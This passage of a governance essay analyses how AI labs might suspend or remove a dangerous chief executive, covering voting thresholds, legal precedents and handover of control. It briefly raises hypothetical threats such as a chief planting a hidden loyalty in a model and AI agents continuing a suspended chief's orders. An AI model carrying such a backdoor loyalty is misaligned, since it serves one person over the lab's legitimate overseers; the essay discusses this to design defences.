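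Ferreira and Li accept that verifiable proof of withholding would help if the chief's contract could penalise it, but they leave this out because the strategic problems a chief faces are too complex to specify in advance. A contract could still specify simpler acts, such as deleting a log or lying to an auditor. Suppose the board and bonus stay as they were before AI, and a chief who hides a failure loses both the job and the bonus if the directors can prove it. With the values in the diagram, a one-in-seven chance of proof would be enough to make asking the board worthwhile. Ferreira and Li do not make this calculation, and it assumes that the directors never accuse an honest chief.

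Severance could also encourage candor. The model caps severance, partly because American tax law penalizes very large payouts. Without a cap, a company could keep a fully independent board and still offer enough severance for a failing chief to admit failure, as long as replacing the chief was worth more to the company than the job was to the chief. A lab could apply the same idea by paying full severance to a chief who reports a serious mistake and then loses the job, and nothing to one who conceals it. Its definition of cause would have to include concealment but exclude honest mistakes.

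## How many votes should it take?

Logs and auditors can improve the evidence about a chief executive, but the people who judge it will usually still be unsure. A voting threshold determines how sure they must be before they act, and the right level depends on how much harm would come from wrongly removing a chief executive and from wrongly keeping one.

Let $p$ be the probability that the chief is dangerous, given the evidence. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false removal and $C_M$ the cost of a missed one. Removing the chief is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)C_F$. Keeping the chief has an expected cost of $pC_M$. Removal is the better choice when $pC_M > (1-p)C_F$, which rearranges to

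$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If failing to remove a dangerous chief executive is as bad as removing a safe one, the judges should act once danger is more likely than not. If it is three times as bad, they should act once the probability of danger exceeds 25 percent.

A short suspension justifies a lower threshold than removal because a wrongly suspended chief executive comes back. Suppose a wrongful suspension does a tenth of the damage of a wrongful removal, and a missed case does as much damage as before. The threshold then falls from 25 percent to about 3 percent. This reduction depends on whether the company stays intact during the suspension. Sam Altman was out of OpenAI for less than five days in 2023, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. If a lab has not prepared for a suspension, it may do almost as much damage as a removal.

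### Five judges

Suppose five judges vote independently on whether to sideline a chief executive. Each votes to sideline a dangerous executive with probability 0.8 and a sound one with probability 0.1. These figures are invented, but they describe fairly good judges.

A two-vote rule misses a dangerous chief only if no judge or only one votes to act. The probability of that is $0.2^5 + 5(0.8)(0.2^4)$, or 0.7 percent, so the rule catches 99.3 percent of dangerous chiefs. The same method gives the other results in the table, whose last two columns assume that 1 percent of chiefs are dangerous.

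| Votes needed | Dangerous chiefs caught | Sound chiefs sidelined | Chance that a sidelined chief is dangerous | Chance if the chief got exactly that many votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 8.1% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.86% | 53% | 20% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.05% | 94% | 90% |

A rule that rarely sidelines a sound chief executive can still be wrong about half the time it acts, because sound chief executives are much more common than dangerous ones. If 10 of 1,000 chief executives are dangerous, a three-vote rule sidelines about nine of them, along with eight or nine of the 990 sound ones.

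The cost rule should be compared with the last column. Chiefs sidelined under a two-vote rule have an average chance of danger of 11 percent, but that average is raised by those who get three, four or five votes. A three-vote rule would sideline those chiefs too. The two-vote rule adds only the chiefs who get exactly two votes, and their chance of danger is only 0.7 percent.

If a missed removal is three times as bad as a false one, the judges should remove a chief executive when the probability that he or she is dangerous exceeds 25 percent. Three votes out of five put the probability just below that threshold, and four put it well above. A mistaken suspension does less harm, so the threshold for suspension is only about 3 percent, and three votes are enough. The five judges could therefore suspend a chief executive by three votes and remove one by four. If a missed removal is more than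 about four times as bad as a false one, three votes justify removal too. A two-thirds rule like the one in the 25th Amendment would always require four of the five votes, and would leave about a quarter of dangerous chief executives in office.

Setting the threshold by comparing the harm of a missed removal with that of a false one seems to fail when the feared harm is catastrophic. If a missed removal were 1,000 times as harmful as a false one, the threshold would be a 0.1 percent chance that the chief executive is dangerous. The assumed chance for any chief executive is already 1 percent, so the judges would have to sideline all of them before anyone had voted.

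The rule goes wrong because it treats the successor as harmless. If the successor is dangerous with probability $s$, removal is worthwhile only when

$$p > \frac{C_F + sC_M}{C_F + C_M}.$$

This threshold never falls below $s$, however large $C_M$ becomes. A chief with exactly two votes against them has a 0.7 percent chance of being dangerous, lower than the 1 percent chance for an untested successor. Two votes from these judges would therefore never justify a permanent removal. They might justify a suspension if the interim chief could do less harm than an ordinary chief, for example because they had no authority to copy an unreleased model.

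Some experimental evidence supports setting thresholds by the seriousness of each type of error. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, such as checking facts and reviewing code. They chose voting thresholds using half the items and tested them on the other half. Compared with always using a majority, the best method reduced errors, weighted by seriousness, by about 16 percent. More than four-fifths of that gain came from taking into account how serious each type of error was, and the rest from allowing for the models' tendency to make the same mistakes. The tasks had known answers and the voters had nothing at stake, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much a board would benefit.

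### Loyal judges, repeat votes and shared evidence

The five-judge results depend heavily on the judges being honest and independent. The next table changes one assumption at a time. Every row requires three votes except the last, which requires five of nine.

| Arrangement | Dangerous chiefs caught | Sound chiefs sidelined |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent judges | 94% | 0.86% |
| One seat is empty | 82% | 0.37% |
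| Two judges always support the chief | 51% | 0.1% |
| Two judges always oppose the chief | 99% | 27% |
| Twelve independent monthly votes | Almost 100% | 10% |
| All five follow one shared report half the time | 87% | 5.4% |
| Nine independent judges | 98% | 0.09% |

If two judges are loyal to the chief, the other three must all vote to act, which has a $0.8^3$, or 51 percent, chance of happening. Lowering the threshold to two votes would raise the catch rate to 90 percent but also let any two enemies of the chief act alone. Choosing different judges is safer than changing the threshold. *More, better or different?* (2024), a paper on the mathematics of group decisions, cites work showing that when members are strongly biased, a committee's composition can greatly affect its chance of being right. No threshold would help at SpaceX, where Elon Musk can reportedly be removed only by a vote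 of his own class of shares.

If removal takes a fixed number of votes, an empty seat has the same effect as a vote to keep the chief executive. Anthropic's trust has left a board seat empty for months. A rule can avoid this by setting a deadline for filling vacancies or by counting votes as a share of filled seats.

Repeated rounds of voting favour whoever wants the chief executive removed. A sound chief executive has a 0.86 percent chance of losing any one round, but about a 10 percent chance of losing at least one of twelve monthly rounds. If two votes were enough for removal, the yearly risk would be 64 percent. These yearly figures assume that each round is independent. Judges who look at the same evidence every month will mostly vote as they did before, so the true yearly risk lies between the figures for one round and for twelve. A rule that allows a new round only when there is new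 evidence would keep the risk near the one-round figure.

Repeat votes can help if the threshold is higher. With independent monthly votes, a four-vote rule catches 93 percent of dangerous chiefs within two months and removes only about 0.6 percent of sound ones over a year. It removes fewer sound chiefs than a single three-vote decision and misses only slightly more dangerous ones. The drawback is a delay of a month or more, which may be too long if a chief is already copying a model.

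Shared evidence does more damage than repeat votes because it undermines the reason for having several judges. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and all judge independently, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that votes are independent only if the truth is the most recent influence they share. Votes based on the same evidence fail that test, so if the evidence is misleading, adding jurors will not correct the error.

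The four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 shared some of their evidence, because all of them had Ilya Sutskever's document. Some also drew on their own dealings with Altman, so their four votes were stronger evidence than one opinion but weaker than four independent ones.

In the shared-report row of the table, the five judges vote as one half the time, with the same 0.8 chance of voting to remove a dangerous chief and 0.1 chance of voting to remove a sound one. False removals become about six times as common, and the chance that a removed chief is dangerous falls from 53 to 14 percent. A higher threshold barely helps. A four-vote rule still removes 5.0 percent of sound chiefs, because a misleading report persuades all five judges at once.

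A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a split one. In this example, a chief with four votes against them has a 90 percent chance of being dangerous, as before, because a split vote shows that the judges made up their own minds. With all five votes against the chief, the chance is only 10 percent, because the judges were probably all following the report. Li and Hai find a similar effect in their model when errors are more closely linked in bad cases than in good ones. In a removal, the bad cases would be those where a forged dossier or a false rumour made a sound chief look guilty to every judge. Each judge should therefore record what they relied on as well as how they voted.

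A larger body reduces both kinds of error if its members are independent. Nine judges requiring five votes do better than five requiring three on both counts. But Li and Hai show that shared errors limit the improvement. In their model, a majority of an infinitely large committee is still wrong with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of one member, $\rho$ measures how far the members' errors move together, from 0 to 1, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each member is right 80 percent of the time and $\rho$ is 0.6, the error rate falls from 20 percent for one member to about 14 percent for an infinite number. The average value of $\rho$ for language models from different families was close to 0.6. Repeated answers from the same model were almost perfectly correlated, and taking a majority of three of them hardly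 reduced errors at all. A lab that asked several copies of its own model to assess its chief would be getting close to a single opinion.

Giving the judges less information to keep them independent can leave them less able to judge the case. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. Judges who pool documents and question witnesses together learn more, but they also pick up one another's mistakes. A reasonable compromise is for each judge to write down a provisional view before the discussion, and for different people to check different parts of the evidence. Adding judges also raises the risk of a leak, which would warn the chief executive.

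### Requiring two bodies to agree

A lab could require two separate bodies to approve a removal. Suppose each body has five judges and needs three votes to act, and all ten judges are independent. If both bodies must agree, they catch 89 percent of dangerous chiefs and sideline only 0.007 percent of sound ones. If either can act alone, they catch 99.7 percent but sideline 1.7 percent.

If the ten judges are independent, though, there is no reason to divide them. A single body of ten requiring five votes catches 99.4 percent of dangerous chief executives and sidelines 0.16 percent of sound ones. Two bodies of five that must both reach two votes do slightly worse on both measures.

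Two bodies are worth having when each makes its own inquiry. In the earlier example, where judges follow a shared report half the time, two bodies using the same report still sideline 5 percent of sound chief executives. If each body commissions its own report and the reports' errors are independent, they sideline only 0.3 percent, but they catch 76 percent of dangerous chief executives instead of 84 percent. The second body therefore needs its own investigators and members who do not sit on the first. OpenAI's two boards would do little to check each other because nine people sit on both.

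Requiring two bodies to agree on a removal also lets the chief block it by controlling either one. A lab can limit this risk by letting either body suspend the chief briefly, while still requiring both to agree on a removal. A chief who controls one body could then block the removal but not the suspension. This arrangement makes false suspensions more frequent, which is acceptable only if the lab can keep functioning during a suspension.

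### Why boards rarely dismiss a chief

Unlike the judges in these examples, who vote on the evidence alone, real directors have other reasons to hesitate. Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, built a model in which a board gradually learns how able its chief is and weighs the benefit of a replacement against the cost. To match how rarely real boards dismissed their chiefs, he had to assume that the average board acts as if a replacement costs shareholders at least $200 million. Most of that amount was entrenchment, a reluctance to dismiss the chief that does not reflect a real cost to shareholders.

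Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, gives larger figures from the published work. Boards dismissed about 2 percent of chiefs a year between 1970 and 2006, and behaved as if each dismissal cost $1.3 billion. Only $300 million of that was a real cost, such as severance and disruption. Taylor thinks the other $1 billion probably reflects the stress of a dismissal, the loss of a friend or ally, and directors' caring more about their own comfort than about the company's value. Without that $1 billion, his model predicts that boards would dismiss 13 percent of chiefs a year.

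The cost rule shows how much this reluctance could matter. Suppose keeping a bad chief would cost shareholders $2 billion. A board that counted only the real $300 million cost of removal would act once it was 15 percent sure the chief was bad, while one that counted the full $1.3 billion would wait until it was 65 percent sure. Lowering the formal threshold from four votes to three does little if each director privately applies something like the 65 percent standard.

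The $1 billion figure includes all reluctance not accounted for elsewhere in the model, so it could reflect good reasons not to dismiss a chief executive that Taylor did not measure. He also found almost no entrenchment in the larger half of the S&P 500, perhaps because directors there care more about their public reputations. That may apply to the big labs too. He warns that frequent dismissals could deter talented people from becoming chief executives and make those who do more cautious, though some extra caution might be welcome at a frontier lab.

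Later research suggests that boards are more active than the dismissal rate implies. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) counted departures that would not have happened if the company had done well, whether or not anyone called them dismissals. These made up 38 to 55 percent of all departures from 1993 to 2011. About 3 percent of chiefs a year were forced out, according to a standard method based on press reports, the chief's age and the notice given. The rate for founders was 2.5 percent, though the gap between founders and others could be due to chance.

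Jenter and Lewellen also studied 412 chiefs whose companies had been involved in misconduct, such as misstating accounts. Their annual departure rate was about 21 percent, compared with 12 percent in other years. But misconduct did not significantly increase departures when the company's stock had done very well, which suggests that boards will overlook misconduct under a successful chief. This is the most worrying result for an AI lab, where a dangerous chief may also be making investors rich.

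Boards also make the opposite mistake, dismissing chief executives for results outside their control. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan examined 875 forced departures between 1993 and 2009 and found that boards were significantly more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the whole industry had done badly. An industry slump misleads every director at once, as the shared report does in the example.

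Pressure from shareholders may add to such errors. Barclays counted 27 chiefs of major companies who resigned or lost their jobs in 2024 after campaigns by activist investors, a record at the time (Fortune, 2025). *Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman, Khurana and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes protecting a chief from the board, which keeps bad chiefs in office, from protecting the board from shareholders, which can help if shareholders blame a chief for bad luck. The paper used data on dismissals at large American companies from 1994 to 2007. Companies whose boards had more protection against takeovers seemed to make better decisions about whom to dismiss and whom to keep, and the benefit was greatest where more of the directors were independent.

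These results come from comparing companies that differ in other ways, and Fisman and colleagues accept that such protection is bad for companies on average. The results still give some support to arrangements like OpenAI's special class of stock, which keeps investors from replacing the directors, as long as the directors are independent of the chief executive.

### What dismissal records cannot show

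Researchers do not agree on which departures were dismissals. *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) compares its records with three earlier datasets and reports that the datasets disagreed about 10 to 25 percent of the time. Of the 4,141 departures it records, 870 were dismissals for poor performance and 153 were dismissals for personal conduct or breaches of policy.

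More recent figures show the same imbalance. According to exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), companies forced out about a third of the 2,705 chief executives who left large American companies between 2017 and 2025, but only 44 departures involved allegations of misconduct. The most common known reasons were relationships with employees and disrespectful behaviour. About 31 percent of announcements gave no reason, and exechange infers many forced exits from clues such as short notice and a falling share price.

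These studies don't measure how often chief executives are dangerous. The records count people whom boards caught and chose to dismiss, so a chief executive who hid serious misconduct until retirement appears as an ordinary departure. We also can't get the 0.8 and 0.1 in the five-judge example from these records, because nobody knows which of the chief executives who stayed should have been removed. The harm in these studies is mostly lost shareholder value, and none of the chief executives in the older samples had an AI system that could replace staff who might have refused an order.

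The labs' own history is too short to show how likely a chief is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose six labs had each operated for five years without a catastrophe caused by a chief. Even if each chief had a 9.5 percent chance of causing one each year, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in those 30 combined years.

That uncertainty matters because the chance that a sidelined chief is dangerous depends on how common dangerous chiefs are. If three votes from five independent judges are enough to sideline a chief, that chance is about 10 percent when 0.1 percent of chiefs are dangerous and 92 percent when 10 percent are. The share of dangerous chiefs is probably higher among those who face a vote, since someone has usually accused them of something, but dismissal records don't show how much higher.

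## How could a sidelined chief contest the decision, and who runs the lab meanwhile?

A chief who loses the vote may contest it. American bank law lets a regulator take away a banker's powers at once and hold the hearing afterwards, while Britain's law on banning financial executives delays the ban until the hearing and any appeals are over.

### Suspending before the hearing

Section 1818 of the U.S. Code's banking title sets the timetable once a regulator has served a banker with notice of the charges.

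| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The suspension begins | When the banker receives the order |
| The banker asks a federal court to stay (pause) the suspension | Within 10 days of the suspension |
| The agency holds a hearing | 30 to 60 days after the notice, unless it grants a request for another date |
| The agency rules | Within 90 days of telling the parties that the case is ready for decision |
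| A removal order takes effect | 30 days after the agency serves it |
| The banker petitions a federal appeals court | Within 30 days of receiving the order, which stays in force unless the court pauses it |

A banker whose hearing falls on the sixtieth day could wait 150 days or more for a ruling, because nothing limits the time between the hearing and the day the agency declares the case ready. Unless a court stays the suspension, it lasts until the agency drops the charges or a final order takes effect. Resigning doesn't end the case, since the agency can still bring charges up to six years after the banker leaves.

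By requesting a stay, the banker can quickly reach a judge who does not work for the regulator, and the request can succeed. In *Anonymous v. Federal Deposit Ins. Corp* (1985), the US District Court for the District of Columbia granted a temporary stay on August 22, 17 days after the FDIC served its notice. The court sent the suspension order back to the FDIC because it found that the agency lacked criteria for deciding when an emergency suspension was justified.

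The leading case on whether it is fair to suspend someone before a hearing is the US Supreme Court's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). A grand jury indicted Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank, for making false statements to the FDIC and to his own bank. The FDIC suspended him under a separate provision for bankers facing criminal charges, which requires a hearing within 30 days of a request and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. Mallen requested a hearing four days after receiving the order, and the FDIC scheduled it for 19 days after his request. He sued before it took place. A district judge blocked the suspension on the grounds that the law guaranteed neither a prompt ruling nor a chance to present live testimony.

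The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that the government may act before a hearing in limited cases that demand speed, if it has an important interest and substantial assurance that its action is not baseless. Here the interest was protecting depositors and public confidence, and the indictment provided the assurance because a grand jury independent of the FDIC had already found probable cause. To decide how long a suspended banker can fairly wait for a ruling, the Court weighed the harm of delay to the banker, the government's reasons for the delay, and the chance that the suspension was a mistake. It accepted a wait of up to 90 days. It reasoned that a rushed ruling can also hurt the banker, and that a suspension adds little to the damage an indictment has already done to the banker's reputation.

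Much of that reasoning would not carry over to an AI lab. A suspended chief will rarely be under indictment, so nobody independent will have checked the evidence. The suspension may also be the first public accusation and cause most of the damage to the chief's reputation. *Mallen* did not settle whether a regulator could keep someone suspended for 90 days on its own findings alone. A law on AI labs could therefore require an outsider, such as a retired judge, to confirm within two days that the evidence looks genuine and would, if true, be a ground for removal. The constitutional rule binds only the government, so a board or trust could act without this step, but including it would help them persuade the staff.

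The Court contrasted Mallen's case with that of a racehorse trainer whom state officials had suspended for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for drugs. The trainer was as likely as not to serve the whole suspension before the state had to prove anything, and the Court had held that this was unconstitutional. A short suspension therefore needs a fast hearing. If a lab suspends its chief for three weeks and holds the hearing in the fourth, the hearing comes too late to shorten a mistaken suspension.

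### Hearing the case before the ban

When Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) decides to ban an executive, it issues a decision notice, and the executive can refer the case to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court. *Part IX Hearings and Appeals* of the Financial Services and Markets Act bars the FCA from acting on the notice until the deadline for a challenge has passed or, if the executive challenges it, until the tribunal and any appeal court have finished with the case.

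Jes Staley, the former Barclays chief whom the FCA banned over a misleading letter about Jeffrey Epstein, used this right. The letter played down their friendship, but emails showed that Staley had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends and had been in touch with him in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025).

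On May 30, 2023, the FCA decided to ban Staley. The tribunal ruled on disputes about witnesses and documents in December 2024, and the main hearing then took 14 days, as Outer Temple Chambers notes. On June 26, 2025, the tribunal upheld the ban, finding that Staley had been reckless and that some of his evidence lacked credibility. It cut his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million because Barclays had meanwhile withheld shares he might have received. The ban took effect with the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) on July 23, nearly 26 months after the FCA's decision.

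That wait was not unusual. The FCA published its decision to ban Markos Markou, the chief executive of a mortgage broker, in 2021. The tribunal told the FCA to reconsider, the Court of Appeal sided with the FCA, and the case ended only in July 2025. In the Upper Tribunal case *Fenech and Dunne v The FCA*, the hearing was scheduled for January 2026, two years after the two people involved received their decision notices.

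The delay did little harm in Staley's case because he had left Barclays in 2021. 4 Stone Buildings' *Staley v FCA* (2025) calls the case the FCA's first attempt to ban a current or former chief of one of Britain's four largest banks, so there is no record of how the procedure would work against one who is still in office. A dangerous chief who stayed in charge of an AI lab for two more years would have time to complete almost any plan.

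A lab could compromise, as American law on public employees does, by suspending its chief at once and hearing the chief's answer before any removal. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the US Supreme Court explained that an employee whom the state can dismiss only for cause is entitled to a limited hearing before dismissal and a fuller one afterwards. But it held that the state had not violated the Constitution by suspending such an employee without pay before any hearing. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 without first hearing his answer.

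### Delaware's court for disputed offices

A Delaware board can dismiss its chief at a regular meeting without warning, as Posgate (2014) explains in *Baker Botts Prevails in Critical Delaware Supreme Court Case*. The chief can then sue under Section 225 of the state's corporation law. The section, as published by Counsel Stack, lets any stockholder, any director, or an officer whose position is in dispute ask the Court of Chancery to decide who holds an office and whether a removal or resignation was valid. The court can order the company to produce its records and can punish officers and directors who disobey. The case can reach trial within 90 days, or sooner if it is urgent, according to McNally (2017).

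One Section 225 case closely resembles a dispute that a founder-led lab might face. Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro and held a majority of its votes. On November 1, 2012, the directors dismissed him as chief executive and appointed one of themselves interim chief. Cleary Gottlieb's *Terminating the CEO* describes how Klaassen stayed on the board and agreed to join two of its committees. In June 2013 he declared the dismissal invalid, sued, and on the same day used his votes to try to replace some of the directors.

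The Court of Chancery upheld Klaassen's dismissal in October 2013, about four months after he sued. He had argued that the directors gave him no notice and used deceptive tactics. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court held that such a complaint could make the dismissal at most "voidable", meaning it stood unless a court set it aside. The court also held that he had lost the right to challenge the decision by waiting and appearing to accept it.

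A lab should still avoid tricking its chief. Fox Rothschild's *DGCL Section 225* mentions a case in which the court reinstated a director who had been tricked into resigning. Careless records can also land a lab in court. JD Supra's *Bait-and-Switch Board Meetings* describes a dispute in which directors removed two officers at a meeting in March, took no minutes at the time, and produced written resolutions dated April 8. They then had to ask the court to confirm the removals.

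Four months is fast for a court but a long time for a lab to have a disputed chief, and some cases take much longer. *Chancery Determines in Section 225 Action That Board Members Were Properly Removed* (2023) reports that a suit over the removal of the board of the company Cerego began in 2022 and led to a ruling in September 2023. The appeal lasted until June 2024.

While a case is pending, the court can issue a status quo order. The order typically specifies who runs the company, permits ordinary business, and requires notice or permission for unusual actions such as issuing shares or selling a division. It often leaves in place whoever is running the company when the case begins, so a chief who still controls the staff and the computers starts with an advantage.

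A standard order might not protect an AI lab, because copying a model or changing its training can be ordinary business there. The lab's lawyers should have a draft ready that forbids particular acts, such as copying unreleased models, deleting logs or changing whom a model obeys. Prevention matters because the court in a Section 225 case can decide who holds an office but cannot cancel a transaction that someone obtained unlawfully, as *Delaware Supreme Court Emphasizes the Limited Scope of Section 225 Cases* (2024) explains. If the chief had already sold access to a model, the lab would need another lawsuit to reverse the sale. SpaceX is a Texas company, so Section 225 would not cover a dispute over Elon Musk's position there.

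### Secret and technical evidence

How much a judge would have to learn about AI depends on who dismissed the chief. A board that can dismiss without cause needs to show only that it voted properly and did not act in bad faith, which the judge could assess from minutes and emails without training records. But if a trust or regulator can act only for cause, the judge may have to decide whether the chief ordered engineers to plant a hidden loyalty in a model.

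A court challenge could take a long time. The Upper Tribunal needed 14 days to hear a case that depended largely on a letter and a set of emails. In a hidden-loyalty case, the judge would also need experts to explain the training data and logs, and the two sides' experts would probably disagree. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle, since courts can seal documents and close hearings. The lab would still have good reason not to send an unreleased model to a courthouse, so the experts would have to examine it on the lab's own computers.

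A judge could make a first ruling much sooner, within two weeks, by deciding from documents whether a suspension should continue and hearing witnesses later. In *Mallen*, the Supreme Court held that a suspended banker has no automatic right to present live testimony. *Section 225*, a collection of case notes, reports that in September 2026 Delaware's chancellor decided a dispute over a director's removal after a trial conducted entirely on paper. Relying on documents works badly when the outcome depends on whom to believe, as it often does when someone is accused of lying.

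A standing expert panel could help most with the technical facts. The Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley -v- The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) lists a judge and two other members, and a lab could appoint a similar group in advance, with a retired judge and two specialists in AI and computer security. The panel would learn how the lab's logs work before any dispute arose, so it could answer narrow questions within days, such as whether a log is genuine, whose account gave an order, and whether the training data contains what the accuser says it does. The judge or the board would use the panel's findings to decide whether the chief should stay.

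Arbitration would go further by moving the whole dispute to private judges whom the parties choose. The chief would agree to it when taking the job, and the contract could require a decision within 21 days from people who understand AI. But arbitration generally binds only those who agree to it, so stockholders who had not agreed could still go to court, and arbitrators need a court to enforce their decisions. Employees would also learn nothing from a confidential ruling, so the contract should require the arbitrators to publish a short summary. Having a panel settle the technical facts for a court seems better, because banks and suppliers give more weight to a court's ruling on who is chief.

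The chief needs a fair chance to answer the accusation, but suspension cuts the chief off from the lab's records, including any that would prove it false. The chief's lawyer and an independent expert should therefore be able to search a copy of the logs under supervision.

### Nvidia's 11 days

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI labs use, reportedly lost its chief executive in November 2026 and took him back 11 days later. Jensen Huang, a co-founder, had led the company for 33 years. *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid mounting scandals* (Steele, 2026) attributes his departure to press reports about his personal conduct. The board reportedly appointed a committee of independent directors to investigate reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him.

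On November 12 Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. It gave no reason. Colette Kress became interim chief executive while remaining chief financial officer, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair. The board began looking for a permanent successor. According to *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the board ruled out Huang's return on November 17, when the company reported its quarterly results.

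Six days later the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him. Nvidia said that meetings with Huang had satisfied the directors about his candor and ability to lead. They had also received "input from senior levels of the United States government", which made them confident that his return posed no national security risk. *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares had fallen almost 33 percent after Huang admitted to one of the affairs, and rose about 29 percent on his return.

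The case is evidence that a large company can replace its chief in a day and keep working. Kress had been Nvidia's finance chief since 2013, and the company published its results on schedule five days after she took over. The case also suggests that a chief can return after a short absence under new restraints. Jones stayed on as chair, a new committee of independent directors will oversee security and export controls, and Nvidia is hiring a compliance chief who will report to a board committee.

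However, the Nvidia case doesn't show how a suspension would work, because Huang resigned. Nobody had to prove anything against him, and there was no appeal or date for his return. Dotson notes reports that the board was already discussing his replacement, so he may have had little choice, but he did not publicly fight to keep his powers. Kress therefore never had to run the company while he tried to get back in, or stop him from copying a frontier model or giving orders to AI agents that could carry on his work.

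Nvidia's board reinstated Huang before its investigation had finished. This can be reasonable, because a full inquiry may take months, and keeping a chief out for that long could amount to a removal. The directors had to decide only whether it was safe to have him back. But they have declared their confidence in him, which will make it harder to act if the committee finds something serious. A lab's board could avoid this by announcing that a return is provisional until the inquiry is finished.

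The government's part in the decision is hard to assess because Nvidia did not identify the officials or describe their evidence, and because the government has its own interest in who runs the company. Asking officials whether a chief is a security risk still makes sense, since they may have intelligence that no company can obtain. A lab's board should ask them a specific question, request a written answer, and treat that answer as evidence rather than permission.

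### What must change hands at once

A suspension is only effective if the lab stops following the chief's orders. U.S. banking law partly addresses this by making it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, for a suspended banker to knowingly take part in a bank's affairs, even indirectly. If suspensions leave a national bank's board without a quorum, the remaining directors exercise all its powers. If regulators suspend every director, the Comptroller of the Currency appoints temporary ones. These rules establish who has legal authority, but a lab also has to transfer practical control.

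| What changes hands | What the chief could do with it | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Give managers competing orders | The chair tells everyone who is in charge, and promises to protect anyone who refuses the chief's orders |
| Money | Pay allies, lawyers or a new venture | The banks remove the chief's authority, and large payments need two signatures |
| Suppliers | Ask a cloud company to cut off the lab or redirect its computers | Each supplier gets a signed notice and confirms it with a contact named in advance |
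| Models | Copy, alter or delete them | Security staff close the chief's accounts, replace shared passwords and keys, and pause the copying of unreleased models |
| AI agents | Leave them working on earlier instructions | Engineers pause agents that act for the chief, and the interim chief decides which to restart |

Transferring control of AI agents needs the most preparation. An employee who hears that the chief is suspended can stop and ask questions, but an agent may carry on with a task the chief assigned a month ago, and it may have started other agents. Closing the chief's account might not stop any of them. The lab needs a register that links every agent, including those started by other agents, to the person whose instructions it follows. Pausing all of them at once could be dangerous if some are monitoring a training run, so the register should also mark the agents that need a person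 to take over before they are paused.

Closing the chief's accounts would not protect the lab against a model with a hidden loyalty to the chief. The model might recognise the chief through an ordinary customer account, or act on the chief's behalf without receiving any message. Until evaluators have checked the current model, the lab should give its most sensitive work to staff or to an older model that they have already examined.

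The lab should cut off the chief's access when it delivers the notice, since even an hour's warning could be enough to copy a model. The head of security, who normally answers to the chief, must know beforehand whose order to obey. The rules could require a joint instruction from the board's chair and an outside lawyer, and the lab could rehearse the transfer of control once a year. Speed also matters when a chief is incapacitated, since kidnappers, for example, might have the chief's phone and passwords.

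The rules need to cover company lawyers and company money separately, because both sides will want to use them. *Section 225* describes a 2025 Delaware case in which a company's lawyers used its funds and procedures to help one group of directors oust another director. A lab could pay for separate lawyers for the chief and the board, with the same spending limit for each, and tell its own lawyers to stay out of the dispute.

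### The interim chief and the end of the suspension

Someone has to take over within minutes, so the board should choose an interim chief long before it needs one. Unlike OpenAI's interim chiefs in 2023, the candidate should agree in writing to serve for the whole suspension, even if the staff protest. The board also needs a second candidate in case the first helped with the conduct in question, supplied the evidence or is related to the chief, as Daniela Amodei is at Anthropic.

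An interim chief who hopes to get the job permanently has a reason to make the chief look guilty. Barring the interim chief from the permanent job would remove that motive, but it could put off the best candidates. A narrower rule could bar the interim chief from taking part in the investigation.

Neither side should do anything during the suspension that would make its outcome irrelevant. The chief should not delete records, recruit the lab's staff for another company or use stockholder votes to replace the directors, as Klaassen tried to do at Allegro on the day he sued. Unless a law bans such voting, as banking law does, the lab would need the chief to sign a voting agreement on taking office. A controlling stockholder may refuse to sign, and then only a law could impose the restriction.

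While the chief contests the decision, neither the board nor the interim chief should appoint a permanent successor, merge the lab, dismiss the chief's supporters, or release or retrain a major model. A merger like the one OpenAI's directors discussed with Anthropic in 2023 could make the chief's return impossible, even if the chief deserved to return. The interim chief could make urgent decisions, such as fixing a security flaw that attackers are already using, with the safety committee's approval and a written record for the sidelined chief's lawyer.

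A suspension also needs an end date, or it can become a removal that nobody voted for. A lab could borrow the 21-day limit from the 25th Amendment. The chief would receive written reasons on the first day and a written hearing within a week. The expert panel would report by day 14, and the board would vote by day 21. If the board did not vote to remove the chief, the suspension would lapse and the chief would return.

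The automatic return puts pressure on the accusers to finish, but it gives a guilty chief a reason to stall. The rules could add a day for each day that the chief withholds a password or document, up to a limit of perhaps two extra weeks, and the retired judge would decide who caused the delay. A longer suspension would allow a better inquiry but would do more harm if the accusation were false. Three weeks should be enough to establish whether the chief deleted a log or lied to an auditor, but may not be enough to find a hidden loyalty in a large model.

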